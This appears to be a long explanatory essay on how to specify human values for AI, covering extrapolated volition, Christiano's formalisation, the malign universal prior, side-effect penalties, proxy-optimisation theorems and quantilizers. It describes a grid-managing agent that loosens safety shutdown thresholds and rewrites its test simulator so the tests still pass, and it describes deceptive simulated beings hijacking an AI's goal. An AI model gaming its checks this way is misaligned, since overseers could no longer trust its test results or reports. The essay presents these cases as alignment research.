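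Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so the AI needs a rule for working it out. The AI builds a model of the person from what it knows about them, which might include a complete readout of their brain. It then changes the model in several ways and predicts what the changed person would want.

The first change is that the person "knew more", for example about what is in the boxes. Another is that they "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might realise, after thinking for another week, that three ropes and a teddy bear would be enough.

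The AI also models people as "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others, but his brain shows that he just hates Steve. It also shows that he thinks hatred never justifies killing and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. *Normative extrapolated volition* has a milder example, in which someone wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is kindness. A printout of that person's emotions would reveal a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

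Finally, the people in the model have "grown up farther together". Real people develop in one another's company, and Yudkowsky expects this to make them nicer than they would become in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky names three ways these predictions can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he will complain whether or not he gets one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need years of education before he agreed, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

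The AI then acts where the volitions of many people agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote, but Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing strength against numbers. Agreement should also count for more when it forbids something than when it requires something. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying it, but a poor reason to fill everybody's life with it.

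The procedure also applies to itself. It is mainly meant to determine what people would want to run in its place, which might be a better procedure, a constitution, or nothing at all. Yudkowsky started by describing a pleasant world for the procedure to govern, but settled on this role two days after first writing the essay.

#### What the programmers still have to choose

Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The first version of the procedure has to be precise enough to run and good enough to answer very complex questions. It doesn't have to be perfect, because it can correct its own flaws. This is the proposal's main advantage over a fixed list of values, such as ten moral principles, which can never recover what the programmers left out.

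But the programmers would still make some early choices that influence everything that follows. They decide whose minds to extrapolate, which settles part of the question of whose values count. They also decide whether the AI should act on humanity's combined volition or on each person's separately. Yudkowsky prefers the combined version because it would allow a later vote to leave individuals alone, whereas separate volitions would provide no way to revise the rules between them. Separate volitions also cause trouble with infants. A six-month-old has no aim of becoming an adult human, so an AI that faithfully extrapolated the infant's mind might produce something very strange.

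In the combined version, if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen but still declines to write a bill of rights into the procedure, because he thinks at least three out of ten rights would be wrong. The safeguard might instead be a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Judging well would be hard, since an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed it over interracial marriage.

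If the judge says no, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another procedure, but only a few times. Choosing among three results gives them about $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future, and choosing among sixteen gives them 4 bits. This is a sensible way to measure their influence once the procedures have produced results, but it leaves out the much larger influence they had when they wrote the procedures.

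Muehlhauser and Helm also favour basing machine ethics on what people would want under ideal conditions. But a phrase like "the people we wished we were" is a short description only for readers who know how people form such wishes and which to take seriously. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his essay describes what he wants and not how to do it.

### A person as a program

Eight years later, Christiano (2012) supplied a more exact version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. To Christiano's knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Christiano does not regard it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

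The construction begins with a large set of recordings $D$ of what one person perceives and how that person responds. The designers then define the person as the shortest program that reproduces the recordings:

$$\hat{p} = \text{the shortest } p \text{ such that } p \text{ reproduces } D.$$

Next they specify an imaginary environment $E$ in which this simulated person has a powerful computer, is in no danger, and can think for a very long time $T$. The AI's goal $U$ is whatever the person concludes:

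$$U = \text{the verdict of } \hat{p} \text{ in } E \text{ after time } T.$$

Nobody has to understand the recordings or decide which parts matter. The mathematics fits on a page, and a machine can produce the recordings. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post from 2023, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is easy to define but infeasible to compute.

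However, the AI only has to reason about what the simulation would produce, without running it, much as a secretary can guess what an absent employer would say. Even a weak AI might conclude that a thoughtful person would not want everybody dead, which alone rules out many plans. One worry is that a more powerful AI might not settle for guesses and might turn the solar system into computers to get a better answer, destroying humanity before it learned that it should protect it.

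Small errors in the simulation are less of a problem than they may seem. A slightly damaged brain can behave very badly, but Christiano argues in a comment under *What is paul-boxing?* that this makes the right model easier to find, because a model with such an error makes predictions that don't match the recordings, which rules it out.

The designers still have to choose the person, the age at which the simulation starts, the environment and the time allowed. Picking one person out of eight billion takes only 33 bits, but the result could depend heavily on who is picked. The details of the model also involve moral choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, so perhaps the simulated person shouldn't feel it. But a person who has never been hungry may care less about those who are, so deciding either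 way means taking a position on where moral judgement comes from.

### Is the simplest program the person?

The definition works only if the shortest program that reproduces the recordings is a model of the person who made them. Before publishing the formalisation, Christiano (2011) had already noted in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the laws of physics are simple, the shortest program might instead describe the whole universe and then specify where the recording device is. Such a program predicts the recordings perfectly, but it contains no separate model of the person to extract and put in a quiet room for a thousand years.

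A stranger possibility has become known as the malign prior. Its starting point is the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, which considers every program that fits the data and gives a program of length $|p|$ a weight of

$$2^{-|p|}.$$

A program that is 20 bits shorter than another therefore gets about a million times as much weight. Very short programs can describe entire universes. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, mentions Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules and produce rich patterns. Intelligent beings with preferences might evolve in some of these universes. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was making important decisions with the Solomonoff prior, they could try to influence those decisions.

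The beings would do it by simulating our world and reporting exactly what we observe. A program that describes their universe and how to locate the report in it would then fit all our data. Once they have our trust, they change the report at a moment that matters. A definition that determines the goal of a superintelligence would be an ideal target. The false "person" would match every recording and then, alone in the idealised environment, announce a goal that suits the beings. More recordings would not expose it, because it would match those too.

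Whether this could happen depends on whose program is shorter. The honest program has to specify our laws of physics and then pick out the place where the data comes from among all other places, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust. The beings' program has to specify their laws and starting conditions, and then which simulation to read. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains that the beings might have an advantage because they would simulate only places where somebody makes important decisions. Their program would then have fewer places to choose from, so it would need less information to specify the right one.

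Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that if the beings pick at random from a list of important and exploitable worlds, a program that picks from the same list without the beings should be shorter. That program would contain no one with a motive to deceive. The beings also have to specify where in our world the data comes from, just as the honest program does.

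The reply assumes that a programmer can define "important and exploitable" directly in fewer bits than it takes to describe a universe whose inhabitants know what that phrase means. People who argue that the prior is malign doubt this, because simple laws might produce such inhabitants without anyone defining importance. Nobody can settle this by calculation, since Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

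Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, we should believe in them too, and suspect that a demon has been feeding us our experiences all our lives. Wyeth used to find that kind of reasoning decisive but no longer does, because the Solomonoff prior doesn't account for its user being a physical part of the world. The prior therefore assigns a low probability to the user's data coming from a robot rather than a rock, and may favor an outlandish explanation for something that shouldn't need explaining.

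The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can't use it themselves or simulate anyone who does. A commenter replied that the beings only need a more efficient prediction method than the one they want to exploit, and that such gaps in efficiency are common. Supporters of Christiano's formalisation also can't easily use the objection, because they need an AI in a computable universe to reason usefully about an uncomputable definition. If the AI can do that, the beings might be able to as well.

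Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. To make it malign, the beings would need to evolve quickly in a simple universe, have enormous computing power to spare, and care a great deal about worlds they can never visit. This seems reassuring for ordinary machine learning, which at best approximates the Solomonoff prior, but less so for the 2012 formalisation, because its definition of the goal refers to the exact shortest program.

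An obvious fix is to exclude programs that are too long or too slow. One commenter on Wyeth's post found that a limited version still predicts well, but another pointed out that a time limit would probably exclude our own universe, because computing it is very inefficient. The chosen program would then be a shortcut that happens to predict well, and it might pursue its own goals. Christiano has since written that other methods have mostly superseded this way of modelling a person, and that the more important idea was to find out what a person would decide in a favourable environment.

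### Pointing at people in the AI's own model

A more practical idea is to let the AI learn about the world first. An AI that predicts the world well must know a lot about humans, so its designers might set its goal by pointing to the part of its model that represents humans. This can work only if such a part exists and the designers can find it.

Training an AI to predict people accurately does not guarantee that any one part of it will represent a concept such as "human" or "what this person wants". Suppose engineers build a model of a person with a part labelled "what this person wants" and train it on a huge amount of behaviour. That part will learn to encode whatever reduces the prediction error, which might have nothing to do with wants. An AI might also predict people by tracking cells, chemicals and electrical signals, without any single element that corresponds to "human" or "happy".

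*Ontology identification* is the task of finding the objects of a goal in an AI's model of the world. The related *pointers problem* is that people's values refer to things in their own picture of the world, which may be missing from the AI's. Fred, for example, wants to become "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody, but there are no beings of pure energy. Yudkowsky keeps the wish to be free of hatred and drops the pure energy. That seems right, but he relies on his understanding of Fred to make this choice, and knowing physics alone would not be enough.

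In symbols, let $z$ be a situation as Fred pictures it, $u(z)$ how much he likes it, and $w$ a situation as the AI represents it. The AI can't apply $u$ to $w$ directly. It needs a translation $\varphi$ from its own picture into Fred's, and it then maximises

$$u(\varphi(w)).$$

Often several translations fit everything that has happened so far. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, uses the example of mass, a concept that changed when physicists discovered special relativity. Before Einstein, one quantity measured both how much matter an object contains and how hard it is to accelerate. In relativity these come apart. If the first is $m$, the second, for sideways pushes at speed $v$, is

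$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At 87% of the speed of light, the second is twice the first. An AI built before Einstein to increase the mass of a block of iron might therefore add more iron, or it might throw the block very fast, and no ordinary measurement taken in advance would have told its makers which.

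In his research on concept extrapolation, Armstrong looks for ways to extend a concept sensibly when the AI's picture of the world changes. There may often be more than one sensible extension, and then the AI could at least notice the ambiguity and stay with cases that count under every reading. For "human", this means protecting ordinary people in ordinary bodies and avoiding irreversible decisions about embryos and uploads. This caution is useful, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do when it has to act on a disputed case.

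Even when an AI and a person both know exactly what exists, the AI has to translate the person's values. Fred wants *his* children to be safe. An AI that copied this wish word for word would care about its own children, but it has none. It has to change "mine" to "Fred's" throughout, including in attitudes such as pride or homesickness, where the right translation is much less clear.

### Other ways to ground human values

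Christiano later changed the formalisation to rely less on imaginary people. The newer version asks about people in the real world, under an AI's protection, who pass difficult judgements on to their own wiser successors. The AI has to predict such people anyway, and they wouldn't have to reason inside a strange simulation. But they might be reluctant to admit that something went wrong in their past, since correcting it would mean a different history without them. Christiano would also leave more than ethics for later. In *Indirect decision theory*, he is not yet convinced that designers can't hand even the theory of rational choice over to an AI.

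Another project, metaethical AI, takes the opposite approach and writes the entire procedure as computer code. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world. The code takes models of people's brains, finds the decision-making algorithm each one implements, and works out what a more rational version of the person would value. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, one commenter preferred Christiano's 2012 design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. They also doubted that people's basic norms settle their moral views, which seem to depend a good deal on the status games around them. Some of those games reward people for refusing to reconsider. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, which extrapolates people only as they wish, because some may not wish to be extrapolated at all.

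*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a recent forum post, proposes an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. It objects that nobody knows whether the extrapolation converges, or whether it converges to only one result. Evolutionary psychology, by contrast, is a science with testable claims about what people value and why. It might even provide a theory of error by predicting when moral intuitions will misfire in conditions unlike those in which they evolved.

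The proposal treats an AI as a tool that should serve human beings and want nothing for itself, like a beaver's dam. Biologists count the dam as part of the beaver's "extended phenotype", the effects of its genes beyond its own body, and natural selection tends to shape the dam for the beaver's benefit.

The post acknowledges that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes. They clearly count against an AI killing everyone and in favour of fairness, but they give vague guidance or none about much else. If there are ten possible futures and the intuitions establish only that extinction is the worst, the other nine can still be ranked in any of $9! = 362{,}880$ orders. An AI that has to choose among those nine needs another source of guidance.

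A deeper problem with the theory of error is that calling something an error requires a standard. If the standard is reproductive success, using contraception is usually a mistake, and most people who use it would disagree. If the standard is what people would endorse on reflection, the designers need an account of reflection, which is what they hoped to replace. The post also concludes that giving moral weight to an AI is a "category error", because AI systems did not evolve. Yudkowsky's procedure would leave a question like that to humanity's considered judgement. Building in the post's answer would make the AI's values easier to state, but only by settling a serious moral dispute in advance.

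### An AI without human values

The other plan is to give the AI bounded tasks, after which it stops, instead of trying to give it human values. Such an AI needs only a way to tell when its present task is finished, whereas an AI with a permanent goal needs a score for every state of the world it could bring about.

The people who use an AI can supply the rest of the description as they go. If an AI draws up 1,024 plans for a kitchen extension and the owner picks one, the owner has supplied 10 bits of information about what they want without describing their values. A thousand such choices add up to about 1.25 kilobytes. This information comes from human values, just as a full description would, but people supply it only as questions come up. An AI like this can therefore act before it has the full description, contrary to what VAuroch assumed. But the owner has to understand the plans, or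 they may choose an extension for its view without realizing that it will make the house collapse.

Following instructions also takes more than doing what people literally say, as the example of Fred's boxes shows. When Fred asks for box A, Yudkowsky writes, a helper who knows the diamond is in box B could advise him to ask for box B, open both boxes to show him, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, destroy box A, or let him learn from his mistake. These options differ in how much they respect Fred's control over his own affairs, and designers have to decide which of them the AI may use.

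Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend, Fred, should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at guessing what others really want and too fond of interfering. An AI could follow the same rule, which is far less ambitious than extrapolating what all of humanity would want. But Yudkowsky would not apply it to a genie. If Fred makes a wish that will kill him and tells the genie to stop arguing, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. If an AI obeys completely, its safety depends on the people instructing it.

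### Doing no unwanted damage

The strongest reason to think that instructions still depend on human values is that every instruction has an unspoken condition. Someone who asks a robot for coffee doesn't want it to knock over a child to get it. The condition can be stated briefly as "do no unwanted damage", but what counts as unwanted depends on everything people want.

One response is to discourage all side effects, wanted or not. The AI's score for an action could be

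$$\text{score} = \text{task} - \lambda \, d,$$

where *task* measures how well it did the job, $d$ measures how different the world is from how it would have been if the AI had done nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how much such differences count. The formula doesn't mention human values, but the measure $d$ has to come from somewhere. Suppose it counts the mass of everything that has moved. Breaking a one-kilogram vase then costs 1, while airing a room of 50 cubic metres costs about 60, the weight in kilograms of the air. Deleting the only copy of a novel costs almost nothing. To get sensible results, the designers have to give the vase and the novel more weight than the air, and the reason for doing so is that people care about them.

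A general penalty on changing the world also discourages good effects. A patient's recovery is a large change, so an AI that delivers medicine would score better if the medicine arrived on time but didn't work. Designers could exempt the effects that the person wanted, but then they would have to specify what the person wants.

Designers can still avoid writing a complete description if they include too much rather than too little. An AI that treats a thousand harmless things as precious will be annoying, but nobody will lose anything precious because of it. It can also ask before doing anything drastic. A rough list of things to leave alone is much easier to write than a ranking of every possible future. But so much caution would make the AI less useful. It would struggle with tasks as ordinary as knocking down a wall, and a company that used it would lose business to one with a less cautious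 system.

Some tasks are bounded in time but still depend on fine details of human values. Arbital's *Faithful simulation* considers an AI whose only job is to upload a person. A perfect copy is impossible because the brain is probably chaotic, so the AI has to decide which errors are acceptable, and that depends on what people care about in a mind. A tiny systematic error in how it models serotonin might turn the person into a psychopath, while much larger errors elsewhere might not matter. *Faithful simulation* therefore defines an "adequate" simulation as one that preserves nearly all the value we would have got from the original.

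At the other extreme, some tasks have results that a machine can check. If an AI is asked to prove a theorem, a proof-checking program can verify the proof without any information about people. Human values matter only in how the AI gets its computing power and what else it does while it works. The case for an AI without human values is strongest for tasks like this and gets weaker the more the result has to be judged by people.

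For other jobs, designers could rank human control strictly above finishing the task. An AI that followed this ranking would have to fail at a task rather than work around its rules. It would also have to accept being shut down, which is part of what researchers call corrigibility.

The ranking would save designers a lot of specification. If human control always comes before finishing the job, nobody has to work out how much control to give up to get a job done, and the model always has the option of failing at the job. But the model still has to recognise what reduces human control. Disabling an off switch plainly does, but it is harder to say whether a model reduces a manager's control by giving advice so good that the manager stops reading the reports, or by leaving out a detail that would have changed the manager's mind.

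## How much harm would an error in the description do?

Any description of human values that designers write, or point an AI towards, will probably contain mistakes. The fragility claim is that even a small mistake can ruin the result under strong optimisation. *Value is Fragile* gives the example of an AI that has every human value except boredom and endlessly repeats one experience.

A smaller version shows where the loss comes from. An AI plans a person's next 1,000 evenings, choosing from 100 kinds. The first evening of each kind is worth between 4 and 10 points to the person, with an average of 7. Each repetition is worth half as much as the time before, but the AI doesn't know this. A weak AI that chooses more or less at random will use each kind about ten times. It will calculate a total of 7,000 points, when the true total is about 1,400. A strong AI will choose the best kind all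 1,000 times and calculate a total of 10,000 points, when the true total is 20.

Neither AI valued variety. The weak AI's evenings were varied only because it was bad at finding the best kind, so a better search removed the variety. The strong AI could easily notice that it was repeating itself, but it has no standard by which repetition is a mistake. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that any successful mind would need something like boredom. A maximiser has to explore only until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and can then use the best option it has found indefinitely. Human boredom is different because people want some novelty for its own sake.

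### Leaving out an attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The AI maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

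If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the AI could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The site's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Say the site starts with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement and 6 for each of the others, a total of 18. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the AI ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, assuming that these can't fall below zero. Total utility may well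 rise at first, because revenue starts low, but it ends at about 14.1.

The designers would regret this, but they still have 70% of the best possible result. For the loss to be unlimited, an omitted attribute must be able to fall a very long way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also need a condition on the whole set of possibilities. With $U(s)$ as the utility of state $s$ and $C(s) \le 0$ as the limit on resources, the set

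$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

has to be compact for every $u$, which here means closed and bounded. In other words, a world that changes far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less, or costs more, than the one before. Under this condition, one can name any level of utility, however low, and the AI will end up below it as long as the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough.

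If the AI holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But to do this, it must leave alone things that nobody has listed, which is already the difficulty with penalties for side effects.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the compactness condition is the wrong one. In Neth's example people care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Their utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can be negative, and resources limit them to

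$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best state has about 3.3 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.6. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. People who started with 3 of each are worse off, but people who started with 2 of each are slightly better off. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the AI does harm. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can still fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

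Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. When the condition holds, an AI that fully optimises the proxy leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. The boredom case depends on a similar belief about variety. The theorem explains why a strong optimiser would eliminate variety if its description omitted it, but the belief that a future without variety would be nearly worthless still depends on the thought experiment.

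Neth mentions another limitation: the model covers only "subset proxies", which leave out some attributes. A proxy might instead include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or be based on something merely correlated with what people value.

### A bad proxy can pass a strict test

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that leave nothing out. They imagine researchers who can train an agent until its values agree with human values to some fixed standard, and then let it optimise the world. They ask whether an agent with terrible values could meet that standard.

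Let $f(x)$ be the value that humans give to state $x$, and $g(x)$ the value that the agent gives to it. The agent starts from a probability distribution $p$ over the states and has optimising power $k$. An optimiser is any rule that turns these into a new distribution, $\Omega_k(g,p)$, and meets a few requirements. With no power, the distribution stays as it was. More power never lowers the expected value of $g$. As $k$ grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where $g$ is as close to its highest value as one likes, and the expected value of $g$ approaches that highest value. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which for a finite set of states gives

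$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

The agent's value function $g$ is *catastrophic* for $f$ if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives each state some chance,

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)] = \inf_x f(x).$$

Human value then falls to its lowest possible level. A partially catastrophic function only has to reduce expected human value to some chosen level $\eta$ or below. Both definitions exclude functions that ruin the world under some optimisers and improve it under others.

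The simplest model has a finite set of states $X$, with values between 0 and 1. The standard allows $f$ and $g$ to differ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. Assume that humans value some states more than others but regard none as perfect, so that $f$ is always below 1. Then a catastrophic proxy that meets the standard exists exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}.$$

A single state's share is $1/|X|$, so any permitted error at all is enough. The proxy equals $f$ everywhere except at the worst state, where it equals 1.

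Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People would like both trains to go straight on. Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

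The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, but it ranks the crash highest. This error does more harm the more powerful the agent is. If the four states are equally likely at the start, expected human value is 0.50. A Boltzmann optimiser with the agent's values lowers it to 0.49 at $k = 1$, 0.26 at $k = 10$ and 0.006 at $k = 50$.

The standard soon becomes impossible to enforce as the number of switches grows. Thirty switches can be set in about a billion ways, so researchers would have to rule out an error rate of one in a billion.

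The bound is looser if people regard some states as perfect. As long as $f$ takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy then exists exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{|X_{f=1}| + 1}{|X|},$$

where $X_{f=1}$ is the set of perfect states. The agent has to undervalue every perfect state as well as overvaluing the worst one, because otherwise some optimiser might settle on a perfect state. This is less comforting than it looks. If people gave two straight-running trains a full 1.0, and the agent agreed but also gave the crash 1.0, it would be indifferent between the best outcome and the worst. That agent is not catastrophic by the definition, but nobody would want it to run a railway.

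In a continuous world, even a very strict standard fails to rule out catastrophe. Cross and colleagues represent a state as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, which could record the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. The standard now ignores differences between the proxy and human value $f$ that are smaller than a tolerance $\alpha$, and requires larger ones to occur with probability below $\beta$ in a randomly sampled state. For every continuous $f$ that ranges from 0 to 1, and for all $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy meets this standard. It mostly follows $f$ but has a spike at the worst state, so thin that random sampling will almost certainly miss it. If researchers knew the worst state and it were unique, testing that point would exclude total catastrophe, but proxies that bring human value arbitrarily close to zero could still pass.

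#### Wrong weights

The last model returns to attributes and uses "tradeoff proxies", which address Neth's complaint about subset proxies. The agent cares about everything people care about and always prefers more of each attribute, but it may trade one against another at the wrong rate. It therefore ends at a state where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. If the set of possibilities is bounded, a proxy that brings human value down to $\eta$ exists exactly when one of these efficient states is worth $\eta$ or less to humans. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One such proxy leads it to serve as many meals as it can and give up on satisfaction entirely.

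In Neth's example, the theorem means that an AI that cares about both happiness and beauty can still end with no beauty, so the worst error in the weights does exactly as much harm as leaving beauty out. That happens only if the AI counts happiness at least nineteen times as heavily as beauty. If it counts happiness twice as heavily, it ends with about 3.7 of happiness and 2.7 of beauty, and people lose less than 3% of the best possible total.

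### How likely is a bad proxy?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. They expect most natural proxies that meet a strict standard to be well aligned, and they describe the spike in their proof as not particularly natural. Estimating the probability of a catastrophic proxy would require knowing how training selects among the functions that pass. Trained networks seem to favour simple functions, but the probability that a preference for simplicity assigns to any one function depends on the programming language used to measure its length.

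In the railway example, a random error would usually do little harm. Suppose the agent misjudges one state, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. It prefers the crash only if the misjudged state is the crash and the value exceeds 0.9, which has a one in forty chance of happening.

A small error rate can do more harm in a larger world, because the AI has more errors to choose from. Suppose a world has a million possible states, none truly worth more than 0.9, and the AI's description gives a random 1% of them random values between 0 and 1. About 1,000 of these 10,000 errors will score above 0.9. A strong optimiser picks the state with the highest score, which is almost certain to be one of the errors, so the state it picks is no better on average than one drawn at random. If most states are bad, the result will probably be bad too, even though the AI values 99% of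 states correctly.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for a proxy that equals the true value plus an error. If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, the highest-scoring states are mostly good ones, and optimising the proxy remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, optimising it becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that the outcome can also hinge on whether errors tend to occur where the true value is high or low. So errors need not be random. For example, an AI that has learned what a train crash is will probably not misjudge one crash and get the next one right.

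#### How much information would be enough?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go beyond existence. They give conditions under which any proxy with too little information about human values leads to a catastrophe, if a sufficiently capable AI optimises it. Their minimum number of bits is

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right),$$

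where

$$d(a\|b) = a \log_2 \frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $r^*$ is what people want, $\hat r$ is the proxy, and $V^\dagger$ is the worst expected result that still counts as safe. $\bar V$ is the expected result of optimising the best objective that someone could choose while knowing nothing about human values or the environment, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that result. $p$ is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the outcome it is most able to achieve, if it tried.

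If the safety threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which someone has to supply. A plan for one good outcome is useless if that outcome proves unattainable, so the proxy needs enough information to cover a very long list of alternatives.

That is less than the human genome holds, but Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure. For an AI that writes and maintains a company's software, they estimate that describing a single outcome takes perhaps terabytes and that there are millions or billions of alternatives. Terabytes seem too much for the second factor. Describing one outcome in full may take that much, but picking out *some* safe outcome takes only about ten bits if one outcome in a thousand is safe.

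The number of alternatives is also doubtful. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one future is terrible doesn't help predict the value of a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that $p$ stays tiny if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. But a capable AI could almost always reach *some* future in which people are alive and free, even if it could rarely reach a particular one. If $p$ for that group is close to 1, the minimum falls from 500 megabytes to about 4 bits. The result is best read as a warning about values that don't generalise, and much of the disagreement is about how well human values generalise.

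### Limiting the optimisation

Every catastrophe in these models requires a capable AI. In a comparison by Marklund and colleagues, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal rearranges the world. In another example, an agent that manages an electricity grid's software has the goal of reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, because those shutdowns cause most of the outages, and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not get such changes accepted.

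Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, will improve on doing nothing useful, provided that some of the equally promising uninformed policies turn out better than others. Here too they prove only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, and the designers would still have to find them.

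Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a more specific way to limit optimisation. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. A system that maximised its chance of reducing cancer deaths might do so by making some other fatal illness more common. A quantilizer is less likely to do this because people rarely do.

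No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[c].$$

If a person would take a disastrous action one time in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% does so at most one time in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous, so it covers errors that nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over a longer description of values.

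The protection weakens as the system chooses from a smaller top fraction of actions. At one in a million, the bound allows even a 100% chance of disaster. One critic notes that choosing from the top fraction $q$ is roughly equivalent to a perfect search limited to $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of choice, which is only 6.6 bits for the top 1%. A cure that no human would think of may need far more. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A system that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can be up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as a human to make a particular sequence of moves, even though each move looks fairly normal.

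The designers also need a good starting distribution. If people routinely do something harmful that scores well, a quantilizer will do it more often than they do. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

### What counts as a small error?

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that almost any error in describing what is good would lose everything. She points out that the usual examples are a special kind of small error, because each leaves out a whole value. In the evenings example, an AI might know about boredom but get its strength wrong, believing that each repetition of an evening keeps 60% of the previous one's value when it really keeps 50%. It would still use every kind of evening at least eight times and achieve more than 99% of the best possible result.

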